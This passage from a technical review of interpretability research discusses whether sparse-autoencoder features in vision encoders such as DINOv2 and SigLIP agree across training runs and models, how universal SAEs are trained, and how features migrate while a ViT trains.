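summed over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the original change.

Between 12% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. So some features have a real counterpart in another run, but a user who replaces one dictionary with another can't assume that an edit will carry over.

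A cheaper check compares what the two features add at the edited layer, without running the later ones. Let c be the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ the similarity of the two features' activations across all tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The error at the layer is then

$$1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

With equal strengths, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.95, the check gives 0.20 and the pair passes. If ρ drops to 0.90, it gives 0.29 and the pair fails, even though c, the similarity of the directions, is unchanged. The check wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs on the main test images. Li devised it after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on new encoders.

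The formula also implies that a threshold of 0.7 is lenient. Even if two features with c = 0.7 fire on exactly the same tokens, the error is at least 0.51, so many features that Paulo and Belrose would count as shared would fail this test.

Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 photographs and reused their tokens about 80 times or more. Agreement might be higher with more images, given what Ghosh and colleagues found about data.

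### One code for three image encoders

Comparing different encoders is harder, because a direction in DINOv2 has no meaning in SigLIP's activation space. One can instead compare when units fire. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched for "Rosetta neurons", neurons in different vision models whose activations are correlated over the same image regions. This method looks for matches in models that are already trained, and it can't translate one model's activations into another's.

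In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) train SAEs for three image encoders together so that they share one list of 6,144 features. The image encoders are DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. Each has its own SAE encoder and decoder, but feature 12, for example, is meant to represent the same concept in all three. To line up the patches, they drop the CLS tokens, which SigLIP lacks, and resample DINOv2's patches to the grid of the other two. They also rescale the activations so that no model dominates.

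One training step works as follows:

1. All three image encoders process the same ImageNet pictures.
2. The procedure picks one of them at random, say SigLIP. SigLIP's SAE encoder turns each patch token into a code and keeps only the K largest activations.
3. All three decoders receive this code. Each tries to reconstruct its own model's token for the same patch.
4. The three errors are added up, and the training algorithm adjusts SigLIP's SAE encoder and decoder. The other two pairs wait for their turn.

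If $A^{(j)}$ holds the activations of model j, $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the SAE encoder of the chosen model i and $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder of model j, the loss for the step is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\|A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\|_F .$$

Suppose a patch shows a dog's ear, and SigLIP's code activates feature 12 at strength 2 and feature 40 at strength 1. DINOv2's decoder then outputs twice its direction 12 plus its direction 40. If feature 12 represents grass in DINOv2's decoder, the output is far from DINOv2's real token for the ear, so the error is large. The update pushes SigLIP's SAE encoder to activate the features that represent ears for DINOv2 and the ViT.

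### How much the three encoders share

Reconstruction across models is modest evidence of a common code. Thasarathan and colleagues report a positive R² for every pair of models, which means only that, for example, SigLIP's code predicts DINOv2's activations better than DINOv2's average does. Reconstruction is best when the code comes from the model being reconstructed. On ImageNet, the universal SAE has an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for SAEs trained separately. Sharing a code therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, and least for DINOv2.

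To see which features belong to which models, they count how often each feature fires when each model supplies the code. If $p_i$ is model i's share of a feature's total activations, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i .$$

A feature's entropy is 1 if it fires equally often for all three models, 0 if it fires for only one, and 0.63 if it fires equally often for two and never for the third. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features are at the top of the scale. A second peak lies near 0.6, so the features there mostly fire for two models. Few features have an entropy below 0.2.

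A feature could have an entropy of 1 even if it fired on different patches in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measure the share of a feature's activations that occur on the same patch in all three models. This share is usually between 50% and 80% for the 100 or so most important features. It declines gradually for less important features, and averages 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2. So even features that fire equally often in all three models often fire on different patches.

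Features with more joint activations tend to contribute more to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 over all features and 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 joint activations. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured, because a feature that fires often has more chances to fire jointly and also adds more to the average reconstruction.

The features that the models share include the colours yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, bolts, dogs' faces without the eyes, and the open jaws of animals. Features that fire almost only for DINOv2 respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to one side, the top faces of boxes and the rims of domes. These fit the depth cues that researchers found in DINOv2's own dictionary. Features particular to SigLIP combine pictures and writing, which fits its training on captions. One fires on star shapes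 and the word "star", and another on musical instruments and printed notes.

Thasarathan and colleagues generate, for each model, an artificial image that activates a shared feature as strongly as possible. The images for one feature usually look alike, but simple patterns such as curves appear at a larger scale for DINOv2. For a feature that responds to brown grass, some models' images also contain birds, so a feature with the same label can respond to different things in different models.

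### Does sharing make a feature real?

When the Universal SAE finds the same feature in three differently trained models, this is only weak evidence that the feature reflects something in the world, or something any good image encoder has to represent, because the SAE's training rewards sharing. Only K features can be active on a patch. If one candidate reduces DINOv2's error by 3 and does nothing for the other two models, while another reduces each model's error by 1.5, training favors the second because it reduces the total error by 4.5. The dictionary may therefore leave out features that matter a great deal to one model.

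The same pressure toward shared features makes the unshared ones more convincing as differences between the models. Training kept DINOv2's perspective features even though they were of little use for the other two models. Stevens and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 had no such pressure and relied on inspecting a few examples.

The three encoders may also share biases. Web photographs make up much of the training data for all of them, and the SAE was trained only on ImageNet. If photographers tend to put objects in the middle against a blurred background, all three models can learn that pattern. Some agreement may not require trained encoders. An image encoder with random weights still passes on the colour of a patch, so a universal SAE trained on three untrained encoders might well find shared features for yellow and blue, and would be a useful baseline.

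Some of the universal features also appear in SAEs trained on one model alone. After pairing, 38% of them have a similarity above 0.5 to a feature of the ViT's own SAE, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Randomly drawn directions never reach 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But separate runs on DINOv2 also differ a lot from one another, so many of the features that look new might have appeared in a second ordinary run. Separating the effect of joint training from this variation between runs would require pairing two ordinary SAEs of the same size in the same way.

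Runs that use the same method can repeat the same errors. Training favours feature absorption, so a "dog" feature that misses dalmatians could appear in run after run. Agreement between runs rules out features that depend on a particular random initialisation, but not errors that the training objective favours.

The strongest test would combine these approaches by training separate SAEs on each model from several seeds, keeping the features that recur, and checking whether features from different models fire on the same patches. Removing each feature would then show whether the models' outputs change in comparable ways.

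### Features while the encoder is still learning

The encoder itself also changes during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features through the training of a small ViT with 12 layers and 192 numbers per token. They trained the ViT on labelled ImageNet pictures for 300 epochs (passes through the data), and it reached 72.6% accuracy. At many points in training, they trained a separate SAE with 960 features on the CLS token at each layer.

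One study tests whether a feature from one layer and epoch is present at another by comparing activations over the same images in two ways. It applies the original SAE to the new activations, which works if the feature's direction has stayed the same. It also searches the new layer's own SAE for the feature that ranks the images most similarly, which can find a concept whose direction has changed. The study keeps the higher of the two correlations and uses these values to compute the feature's centre, the average layer at which it is detectable. If a feature is equally detectable at layers 8 and 10 early in training and only at layer 6 later, its centre has moved from 9 to 6. A move of more than one layer counts as migration.

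Most migration happens early in training and goes towards earlier layers, by about 2.5 layers on average where it is strongest. At most about 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch move to deeper layers. The deeper layers settle sooner and more completely than the early ones. Features also become more specific, with the share of active features that respond mainly to one class rising from 8% after the first epoch to 33% at the end in the layers examined.

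This suggests that a dictionary trained on an unfinished encoder may not describe the finished one, especially if the encoder was very early in its training. Features in Sparse CLIP also changed meaning during training.

The study covers only the CLS token of one small network trained on labels, so we don't know whether features in CLIP or DINOv2 change in the same way. SAE instability may also account for part of the apparent change. Järve and colleagues trained each SAE on 100,000 images, so two SAEs for the same layer and epoch might disagree about many features. Reusing the original SAE reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because that method can't follow a feature whose direction shifts. Training two SAEs from different seeds at each point would show how much of the change comes from the vision network rather than the SAEs.
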